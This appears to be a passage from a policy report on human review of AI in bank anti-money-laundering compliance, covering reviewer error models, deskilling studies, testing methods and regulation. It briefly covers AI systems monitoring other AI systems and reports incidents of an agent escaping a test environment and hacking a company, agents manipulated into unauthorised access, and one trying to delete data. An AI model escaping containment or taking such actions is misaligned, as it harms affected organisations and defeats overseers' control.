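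The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so adding a human reviewer would probably now lower average accuracy on more compliance decisions. Banks still have a reason to keep reviewers on those decisions if the AI's few remaining errors are serious and reviewers catch some of them. That would justify sending reviewers selected cases rather than having them approve everything.

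The number of cases people need to review depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The second system was presumably better at flagging its doubtful answers. A bank choosing between two agents by accuracy alone could therefore need a third more reviewers than it expected.

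### Why a better AI may not mean fewer missed errors

Lijo uses a simple model to show how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an AI's draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance that the reviewer has not found it by then is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes to deal with later if not. The reviewer wants to minimise the total expected time:

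V + q[R(1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c·e^(−V/κ)]

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives

q·e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that still contain an error after review. The right side does not contain q, so with a sensible reviewer this share stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the effort.

Lijo's example assumes that finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600. The reviewer lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI is wrong 10% or 2% of the time. Checking a draft takes about 12 minutes at the 10% error rate and about four at the 2% rate, so the better AI saves time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through.

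For a bank, the result depends heavily on who bears the harm from a missed error. Most of the harm from missed money laundering falls on people outside the bank. If the bank counts only its own loss of 110 minutes per missed error, it will rationally let through errors in 5% of drafts, about six times as many as in Lijo's example. Fines increase the bank's loss, but only if someone is likely to discover the error.

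Reviewers who trust the AI too much let more errors through. A reviewer who thinks the AI is wrong 1% of the time when it is wrong 10% of the time will check for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes, and let through errors in about 8.5% of drafts. The bank's productivity figures would still improve. To justify that trust, the bank would have to show that the AI's error rate was low enough to stop checking. In the example, that would take 352 carefully checked drafts without an error for each kind of task.

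Lijo tested part of the model by having an AI review AI-written financial briefs, each with nine figures to check against company filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewing AI checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used only one AI model and did not test people, but banks that use one AI system to check another may have the same problem.

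### Whether people lose their skills

The best-known study of skill loss, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, but the study counted only colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure fell to 22.4% of 648 patients.

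The rate fell by about a fifth in a very short time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the study compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random. The patients may have been different in the second period, or the rate may have been falling anyway.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then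 fell to 36.3% without it. Their final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may drop while people have the tool and recover afterwards. Their trial also can't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

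Compliance staff could be worse off than these doctors. The endoscopists still did the whole examination, and the AI only added a marker to the screen. An investigator stops practising most of the job when an AI agent collects the records, compares the payments and drafts the conclusion. Doctors also learn from the laboratory whether the tissue they removed was dangerous, but investigators seldom hear whether a customer they cleared was laundering money. They would therefore be less likely to notice that their judgement had worsened.

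On the other hand, much compliance skill is knowledge of rules and typical schemes, which people can write down and teach. It may fade more slowly than the ability to spot a polyp on video, though no experiment described here measured this. If the Norwegian doctors did recover, it was partly because they were still working and could practise. Investigators whom a bank has dismissed cannot practise, and their replacements may never have investigated a case from start to finish.

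### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that a person could overrule the software, and others demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument runs as follows:

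1. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. They trust wrong outputs, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.
2. The usual remedies do little. Training and instructions to verify the output do not remove automation bias, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.
3. The promise of human oversight nevertheless reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that would otherwise have seemed too flawed to use.
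4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line employee who approved the decision, and not on the managers and suppliers who chose and built the system.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a criminal risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried that the score might be inaccurate and biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with that. But judges in several places had used their discretion to overrule such scores in harsher and racially biased ways. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

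The third step applies well to banks. A bank could defend a weak monitoring model by saying that a person approves every report, even if that person checked no more than a robo-signer did. The fourth applies less well, at least to penalties from outside the bank. Regulators fined Commonwealth Bank, Starling and bunq rather than the analysts who handled their alerts. Inside a bank, an analyst who closed the wrong case could still be easier to blame than the executive who bought the software.

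Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before it starts. The nearest equivalent for a bank would be to test its reviewers on known errors before telling a regulator that they are a safeguard.

### When review works

Supporters of human review can reply that most of the failures happened under bad conditions. People may do much better if they have enough time, information that does not come from the machine, the authority to overrule it, and feedback on their decisions. Official guidance on meaningful oversight includes similar requirements. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

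Extra time helps people who noticed something but answered too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their volunteers correct their previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained tools, this group missed 10% of the tools, compared with 31% in the group that could not make corrections. But in Wolfe's later experiments, forcing people to slow down did not help, and Weatherford and colleagues cite work in which people who could reconsider their decisions about ID cards still missed the rare mismatches. A bank should therefore make it easy to reopen a recently closed alert, but it can't expect longer deadlines to help reviewers catch errors they do not recognise.

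The best evidence that independent information helps reviewers catch errors comes from child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the scores, and that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score made no sense. Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors. Bank supervisors worry about unnoticed software faults like this one, and the staff reduced the damage without knowing the fault existed. An investigator who reads only an agent's summary could not have done the same, because they would have nothing to check it against.

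Reviewers' authority to stop a decision is harder to test. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment with 280 runs of AI systems that carried out social science research. In one version, a person could refuse to approve a study with a design flaw, and the researchers counted a refusal as a success. A bank should treat an employee who stops a bad decision the same way. But this measure can overstate a reviewer's accuracy, because someone who claimed to find a fatal flaw in every study would never approve a bad one. TD Bank, whose staff could not get the ACH gap fixed, is a clearer example of what happens when employees lack authority.

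Feedback can help or harm, depending on what it leads people to expect. In the experiments by Weatherford and colleagues, telling people whether they had judged an ID correctly made the effect of rarity worse, perhaps because it kept reminding them that almost every ID was genuine. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who classified blood cells on a commercial app. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images shown without feedback, but the researchers varied their share of the practice images, which came with feedback. When half of the practice images showed cancer, people missed fewer cancers in the other images but raised more false alarms.

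Epping and colleagues reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. They asked people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, averaged nine answers, and corrected the average for people's tendency to guess too low. No bank could afford nine opinions on every alert, but a bank could ask each reviewer for a probability instead of a yes or no, and test reviewers on cases with known answers to find out who usually guesses too low.

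Mixing known targets into ordinary work is one of the few methods that have helped people detect rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the known targets throughout the task instead. In one experiment, volunteers' detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The method may not be better than having two people look at everything, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve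 on double screening.

When Becker and colleagues had volunteers look for two different targets and inserted test cases of only one, detection of the other did not improve. If a bank mixed old, confirmed laundering cases into its reviewers' queue in the same way, this would probably keep reviewers alert to familiar schemes but do little to help them recognise a new one.

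## Proposed checks inside each institution

Test cases hidden in a reviewer's queue measure only how well that person handles alerts. A bank also has to find out what its software failed to flag, and the tests for this are well known and mostly simple. Regulators let banks decide whether to run most of them. The FSB's practices for AI are voluntary, US guidance on models does not cover generative AI or agents, and the EU's AI Act mostly exempts compliance software from its human oversight requirements. A New York rule from 2016, written before banks had AI agents, comes closest to requiring the tests that would have caught the faults at Commonwealth Bank and Starling.

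### The FSB's practice on human oversight

The FSB published the final version of its *Sound Practices* on 15 October 2026, four months after the draft. Four of the 12 practices cover how an institution governs AI as a whole, and the other eight cover the life cycle of each AI system, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The FSB expects more of large institutions and of any institution that uses AI in critical functions.

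The tenth practice is human oversight suited to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use of AI. In its June draft, the FSB said it was a common misconception about AI that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It wanted firms to build systems whose output staff can assess, reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, and check whether the reviewers are effective. Staff who monitor a system after launch should not be those who designed it. Changing how a bank rewards reviewers may be the hardest part, because a reviewer with a daily quota gains nothing from spending an hour on a doubtful case.

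The draft's forms of oversight range from a person approving every decision to a person only setting an agent's limits. A firm can move between them, so an agent that has been working alone could go back to needing approval when its accuracy falls. This works only if somebody measures accuracy, and few banks can say how much money laundering their systems miss. For agents that handle payments, the FSB suggested requiring a second approval above a certain value, denying them direct access to payment systems, and logging their steps. The log should include the data an agent opens, because an agent that reads more customer records than its task requires may be exceeding its instructions.

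The draft advised firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything, as well as those who overrule an agent so often that the agent is probably at fault. It accepted that people cannot watch everything and that monitoring "may need to be continuous or performed by AI", though firms and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* described this as an acknowledgement of how little human review can achieve at scale.

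Using one AI system to monitor another is realistic, but an AI monitor tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. As a partial remedy, institutions could apply the FSB's view that comparing models is most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods. By that standard, a few fixed rules and a daily count of records might check a language model better than another language model would.

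The final version is stricter about agents. It calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reported, and warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Recent incidents had worried policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to DIGIT, the FSB also cited a large life insurer that found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

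### Objections to the practices

The FSB (2026) took comments on the draft until 22 July. Respondents included the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and several AI companies. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, opposed turning the practices into prescriptive demands by supervisors and warned that rules could diverge between countries. This worry is reasonable even though the practices are voluntary. The law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, thought supervisors might come to use them as a yardstick.

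Other respondents found the practices too vague. The Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial institutions, wrote that firms need a "scalable mechanism" to turn high-level principles into daily controls. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* asked for practices that are easier to test. EthicAI sells independent assessments of AI, so it would benefit from this change, but the request is reasonable because it is hard to show that a bank has failed to provide "appropriate and effective" oversight.

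If every supervisor prescribed the same detailed tests, banks would all overlook the same faults. Supervisors could instead require each bank to show how many cases its system misses, and let the bank choose how to measure this.

### Sampling cases that raised no alert

To estimate what its monitoring misses, a bank can pick unflagged customers at random and have investigators examine them in full. Suppose the software should have flagged a share p of these customers. The chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is

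1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of including at least one when the miss rate is 0.1%, the bank needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Dividing three by the miss rate gives the approximate number of checks needed. At 20 minutes per customer, 2,995 checks take about 1,000 hours, which a large bank could manage every year.

This assumes investigators recognise every launderer they examine. If they miss 30%, as radiologists did with cancers in ordinary clinical work, the bank needs about 4,280 customers. Even that may be too few, because launderers are rarer here than cancers were in the clinic.

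A sample with no misses does not rule out hundreds of undetected launderers. If the bank checks 2,995 unflagged customers and finds no launderers, it can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, fixed rules left 989,510 people unflagged, so there could still be nearly 990 launderers among them. The rules in that example missed 500 launderers, and a sample of 2,995 would have included none of them 22% of the time.

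Random samples can also miss a fault that affects only one type of payment. Suppose the software skips a type that makes up one payment in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 payments has only a 26% chance of including one of that type. If the bank has 100 types of payment and instead checks 30 large payments of each, it still checks 3,000 payments, but 30 of them are certain to be of the type the software skips. This would have been a good way to look for Commonwealth Bank's missing code, since an investigator would have seen large cash deposits with no threshold reports.

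Sampling just below an alert threshold tests only whether the threshold is too high. The furniture importer's bank had a rule that applied only to sums above £25,000. To test it, the bank could take 200 cases between £20,000 and £25,000 that met the rule's other condition and investigate them as if they were alerts. If 5% of the rule's real alerts lead to a report, and 10 of these 200 cases (also 5%) would lead to one, the bank has no good reason to stop at £25,000. If none would, the threshold is probably about right. The FSB prefers firms to decide in advance what result would count as a failure, which makes it harder to dismiss a finding that would be expensive to act on.

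Testing near the alert threshold usually finds more suspicious cases per hour than reviewing random customers. TD Bank nevertheless stopped this testing for nearly all its rules. The testing can't find payments that never reach the monitoring system, or launderers whom a model ranks among the safest customers.

### Planting known cases

A bank can also send invented customers and payments through its software and check that the software flags them. For sanctions screening, staff enter names from the official list, first exactly as listed and then with changed spellings, reversed word order or a different transliteration. Entering one name picked at random from the UK list would have had about a 99% chance of exposing the fault in Starling's screening.

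Testing transaction monitoring takes more work, because staff have to build a fake account that behaves like a launderer's. It might receive money from eleven strangers and send nearly all of it abroad the next day. The test payments have to start where real payments start, because if staff load them directly into the monitoring system, the test will succeed even when some real payments never reach that system.

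The bank also has to repeat the test, since a program that works at launch can fail after somebody changes another system. Suppliers' updates are a particular problem because they can change the software at many banks at once. Some banks described in the FSB's draft read suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. Running the planted cases again after every update would also catch changes that the supplier did not mention or know about.

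If investigators do not know which cases are fake, the same test can measure how well they review alerts. Suppose they catch 35 of 50 planted cases, or 70%. With so few cases, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so the bank would need more planted cases before comparing one team with another.

The main weakness of planted test cases is that staff can plant only schemes they have thought of, and a supplier that knows the cases can adjust its product to pass them. The FSB recommends "red-teaming" for AI systems, in which staff try to make the system fail. A bank could ask a few people who do not know its rules to move fake money through a copy of its systems without raising an alert. They might well find a method the compliance team had not considered.

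### Running two systems side by side

When a bank replaces its monitoring software, it can run the old and new systems on the same payments for a few months. In one example in the FSB's draft, a lender planned to run its old model alongside a new machine learning model and compare their results. The invented figures below show what a bank could learn from 100,000 payments if investigators reviewed everything that either system flagged.

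| Result | Payments | Suspicious after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems flag the payment | 600 | 90 |
| Only the old system flags it | 400 | 20 |
| Only the new system flags it | 300 | 60 |
| Neither system flags it | 98,700 | not investigated |

The new system found 150 suspicious payments and the old one 110, and the new system raised fewer alerts. Before switching, the bank should look at the 20 suspicious payments that only the old system caught, which these totals don't show. If most of them are cheques, for instance, somebody has probably set up the new system wrongly.

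The bank can also estimate how many suspicious payments both systems missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the new system caught 90 of the 110 suspicious payments the old one caught, or 82%. If the 150 it caught in total were also 82% of all suspicious payments, there were about 183 (150 ÷ 0.82). Investigators found 170, so both systems missed about 13.

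That estimate assumes the systems' mistakes are independent. Different models often miss the same cases, so 13 is probably too low. If both systems receive the same incomplete records, it could be far too low.

### Counting records and overrides

A bank can find incomplete records by counting the payments that leave the payments system each day and comparing the total with the number that arrive in the monitoring system. Counting each type of payment separately can reveal a missing type that is hard to notice in the totals. For example, if a million payments leave and 998,400 arrive, staff could easily attribute the 0.16% loss to payments made around midnight, even if the 1,600 missing payments were every cash deposit made at a machine that day.

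This check, called reconciliation, is probably the best value of the five. A program can run it every night on every record, so the result doesn't depend on which records are sampled or on anyone's judgement. It can't detect a record that arrives with the wrong contents, such as TD Bank's mislabelled international wires. A bank should therefore also count how often each field is blank or contains a default value, and investigate sudden changes.

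Tracking how often reviewers overrule an AI agent helps to detect rubber-stamping, but only after many cases. If the agent makes a wrong recommendation in 3% of cases and a careful reviewer notices 70% of the errors, the reviewer should overrule it in about 2.1% of cases. The chance that a careful reviewer never overrules it is about 35% over 50 cases and about 1 in 40,000 over 500.

The test gets weaker as agents improve. If the agent is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, a careful reviewer has a 70% chance of never overruling it in 500 cases, so the bank can no longer use the record to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. The bank would then have to insert some deliberately wrong recommendations and see which reviewers catch them.

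Overrides can also point to a fault in the software. If reviewers in several offices start overriding the same model in the same week, somebody has probably changed the model or its data. Counting overrides could have alerted managers to the miscalculated child-welfare scores in Pennsylvania.

### New York's Part 504

New York's Department of Financial Services adopted Part 504 of its banking regulations in June 2016, and the rule took effect in January 2017. It applies to state-chartered banks, state-licensed branches of foreign banks, and firms such as money transmitters. TD Bank is a national bank, so the rule does not cover it.

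Part 504 requires each institution to run programmes for transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. The institution must test transaction monitoring from end to end, before and after it goes live. Where relevant, the tests must cover how data move between systems, how transactions are coded, the logic of the detection rules, and the output. The institution must also identify every source of relevant data and make sure the data reach the monitoring system complete and accurate. A bank that followed these requirements carefully would have had a good chance of finding an unmonitored transaction code. However, the rule does not set an acceptable miss rate or the number of unflagged cases a bank should sample.

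By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the institution complied during the previous year. Whoever certifies this has a personal reason to ask whether anyone has done the tests. But certifiers rely on what staff tell them, so they can honestly certify a system with a hidden fault.

The department's first draft, in 2015, would have exposed officers to criminal penalties for false certifications. It would also have banned institutions from weakening their monitoring on the grounds that they lacked the staff to review its alerts. That ban would have covered much of what TD Bank did to keep its budget flat, had the rule applied to national banks. Banks objected, and the department removed both provisions. The final rule instead requires institutions to document areas that need material improvement and their plans to fix them.

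The department has fined firms for wrong certifications. In August 2022, Robinhood Crypto agreed to pay $30 million, partly because it had certified compliance when it should not have. Too little automation can also break the rule. One of Robinhood Crypto's failings was that it took too long to replace a manual monitoring system that could not handle its volume of transactions.

### Guidance on models in the US and Asia

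US banking agencies have separate guidance on models of all kinds, including those that score customers. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to have people who did not build a model check its design, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what actually happened. The agencies called this "effective challenge" and expected the challengers to have the expertise and standing to get a model changed. In anti-money-laundering work, banks rarely learn the outcome, so they have to use sampling and planted cases instead of comparing predictions with results.

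In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a shorter and more flexible version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It covers conventional machine learning but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies considered too new and fast-changing. A bank that uses an agent to close alerts from its customer-scoring model therefore has to work out for itself how much of the guidance applies to the agent. The guidance was never binding, and the bank is still legally required to detect and report suspicious activity whatever software it uses.

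In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines covering all types of AI at every financial institution it regulates. Each institution would keep an inventory of its uses of AI and rate them by how much harm a failure could do, how complex the technology is, and how heavily the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stronger testing, human oversight and control over changes. An agent that closes alerts without approval should rate highly on reliance, even if each alert seems minor. Institutions would have a year to adapt once the guidelines were final.

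In September 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to study how AI could improve their monitoring for money laundering and to submit plans by the end of March 2025. It had good reason to, because fixed rules produce many false positives. But banks may be more likely to choose the same few suppliers if they all have to plan for new software in the same six months.

### Why the EU AI Act mostly leaves out compliance software

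The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Institutions that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most compliance software falls outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. It does not mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. Several entries cover AI used by or for the police, but the Act's introductory text says this category should not include financial intelligence units' administrative analysis of information under anti-money-laundering law. The list also excludes software that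 only confirms a person is who they claim to be, for example by comparing a customer's face with a passport photo. A bank that used the same model to detect crime and to decide who gets a loan would still have to meet the duties for the lending decisions.

The exemption makes some sense, because the high-risk rules are meant mainly to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, and failing to detect money laundering does not violate the customer's rights. But a false positive can lead to an innocent customer losing their account, and the Act gives that customer less protection than someone denied a loan by an AI system.

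The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

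Another EU law, the new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, will require human review of some compliance decisions sooner, from 10 July 2027. Banks will be allowed to use AI in their customer checks only if there is "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions, including those to refuse a customer, end the relationship, or make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a report of suspicious activity. Taking on a new customer also needs human intervention, so a person will have some chance to notice a launderer whom the software rated as safe. Once the account is open, the requirement does not cover individual payments that raise no alert.

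## Proposed monitoring across the financial system

A bank that samples its unflagged customers, plants test cases and counts its records learns only about its own systems. It can't tell whether a launderer its software missed would also have got past every other bank, so someone with a view of many banks has to look for shared faults. Financial authorities have started to record which firms depend on which AI suppliers, and the EU and the UK now oversee some of the largest suppliers directly. Most of this work prepares for outages and cyber attacks, and would do little to uncover software that runs normally but gives twenty banks the same wrong answer. The derivatives industry has come closer to finding shared faults, because the many firms that use a common margin model report its failures to one body.

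### What an authority would need to know

An authority would first need to record, for each bank and each compliance task, the supplier, the product and its version, the underlying AI model, any outside data, and the date of the last change. Suppliers' names alone are not enough, because different suppliers may use the same model, and two banks with the same supplier may run different versions, only one of which has the fault. Dates help because faults often begin with a change. If a supplier updates its product on 3 March and alerts about cheques fall that week at nine of its customers, the authority has good reason to investigate the update, though each bank might attribute its own fall to a quiet week.

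The map shows how far a fault could spread, but the authority has to compare the banks' mistakes to learn whether a fault exists. Suppose it gives twenty banks the same 1,000 invented laundering cases, and each bank's software misses 100 of them. Each bank learns only its own 10% miss rate, while the authority can see which cases each bank missed. If the misses were independent and the cases equally hard, there would be less than a 1% chance that even one case got past ten or more banks. If 40 cases got past that many, the banks would almost certainly have a weakness in common. They might share a model or a data source, or those cases might simply be hard to detect, but launderers could exploit the weakness either way.

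This comparison would be expensive. Each bank would have to build fake customers with months of payments in a copy of its own systems, and the authority would have to write new cases regularly so that suppliers could not prepare for them. A complete map would also be dangerous if criminals obtained it, because they could see which product to study to get past the most banks.

### The FSB's indicators

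In practice, the authorities monitor in much less detail. A large majority of those that answered the FSB's 2025 survey collected data on how firms use AI, mostly through their own surveys. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Only a few tracked correlated behaviour, and only in markets.

Firms answered even simple survey questions inconsistently. Some that had bought a model and modified it reported it as third-party, while others reported it as internal. Twenty banks that had each adapted the same product could therefore appear to have built twenty different systems. The surveys generally did not include the AI suppliers, who know best which customers run which version.

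In its October 2025 report on monitoring AI, the FSB suggested indicators that authorities could choose from, including several on criticality, concentration and substitutability. The FSB calls an AI service critical if its failure or disruption could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations, or its ability to meet key legal and regulatory obligations. Compliance software can clearly qualify because of its role in meeting those obligations, though authorities mostly rely on firms' own judgement of what is critical. Concentration is firms' reliance on one or a few providers. In the 2024 UK survey, the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Substitutability is how easily a firm could switch to another service.

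The table applies some of the FSB's indicators to a fault in compliance software that several banks share.

| Indicator | What it could show | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of critical AI services and their suppliers | Which banks to warn | No, but it would speed up the response |
| Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on connected suppliers | How far a fault could spread | No |
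| Number of firms using each common pre-trained model or source of training data | Hidden links between products from different suppliers | No, but it would show where to compare errors |
| Cost and time of switching | How long banks might be stuck with a faulty product | No |
| Cost and performance of widely used AI services | Whether a good alternative exists | No |
| Degree of automated decision-making | Where few people review the output | No |
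| Reports of incidents at suppliers | Faults that somebody has noticed | Only after a bank or supplier finds it |
| Trends in supervisors' findings on AI models | Similar weaknesses at several banks | Possibly, but slowly |

Most of these indicators measure how exposed institutions are to a fault. The performance figures could mislead, because an authority might count two accurate models as good substitutes for each other, though the most accurate models often make the same mistakes. The FSB acknowledges that direct indicators of correlations, such as measures of how AI models interact, are not yet available.

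A working paper that the FSB cites suggests another way to detect dependence. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2024) found that trading volumes and price swings were associated with ChatGPT outages, which implies that some investors were using it to trade. An authority could similarly check which banks close fewer alerts when a major AI model goes offline. This check might reveal a dependence that a bank did not know about, for example because its supplier had begun to use the model without telling it, but it would miss banks with a working backup.

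Firms and authorities worry about the cost of collecting more data. Some of the FSB's members recommended cutting surveys to a few valuable questions, and one authority credited its very high response rate to a simple questionnaire. With a short survey, authorities can't cover every product version, but they could at least ask each bank which supplier and underlying model it uses for transaction monitoring and sanctions screening.

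### Which suppliers regulators oversee

The EU already has a partial record of which technology suppliers financial firms depend on. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to keep registers of their technology service contracts. The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, used these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A chosen supplier has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

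On 18 November 2025, the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also covers data centres, networks, and providers of technology made for financial services, such as Bloomberg, the banking software company FIS, and LSEG Data and Risk, part of the London Stock Exchange Group. The EU authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes.

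The UK has a similar regime for suppliers it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives 13 July 2026 as the start of oversight for the first four, which are companies belonging to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

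Some of the designated companies also sell compliance products. Google developed the monitoring system that HSBC uses, Oracle sells software for fighting financial crime, and the London Stock Exchange Group sells World-Check, a database that many banks use to screen customers. But the authorities probably chose these companies mainly for their cloud services or market data. Neither list includes Nasdaq Verafin, which makes the sanctions-alert agent, or AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Banks can, however, use some of those developers' models through the designated cloud companies. DORA also exempts financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms, so a bank that licensed its own monitoring tool to its rivals would not be designated.

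Designating more suppliers would only partly help, because both regimes mainly aim to keep services running. The FCA notes that UK oversight is limited to the resilience of the services. An AI supplier could come under the UK regime if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. A supplier whose database became corrupted might well have to report it. But a monitoring model that has always rated one kind of launderer as safe hasn't been disrupted, and its supplier could pass every test of backup and recovery.

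The DORA registers may be more useful than the designations. They record which business function each contract supports and some of the subcontractors behind it, so an authority that heard of a fault in a product could look up which institutions use it. The registers don't record a model's version or a bank's alert threshold, and they omit open models that a bank downloads and runs on its own computers without signing a contract.

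Oversight also has drawbacks. Suppliers designated as critical under DORA pay fees for it, which would matter little to a large cloud provider but might matter to a small compliance software company. Many banks may also mistake designation for an endorsement and move to the designated suppliers. For compliance software, a duty to tell all customers promptly about any serious error might achieve more at lower cost.

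### AI stress tests in the UK

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK's financial authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI, and on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reported in April that the Treasury expected to make its first designations in 2026. The Treasury designated four companies that year, but none is a specialist AI developer.

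Breeden rejected the "wait and see" label but agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was already working on scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, and wanted its wider stress tests to take account of them. It was also adding AI to its tests of cyber and operational resilience, and working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might buy or sell together. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, thought at the time that firms' use of advanced AI did not yet pose systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly.

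By November, the Committee had got part of what it asked for. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 cyber and operational resilience stress test, which examines how firms respond to disruption and restore their services. Another exercise, planned for December 2026, covers how authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving advanced AI happened at once. In October, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

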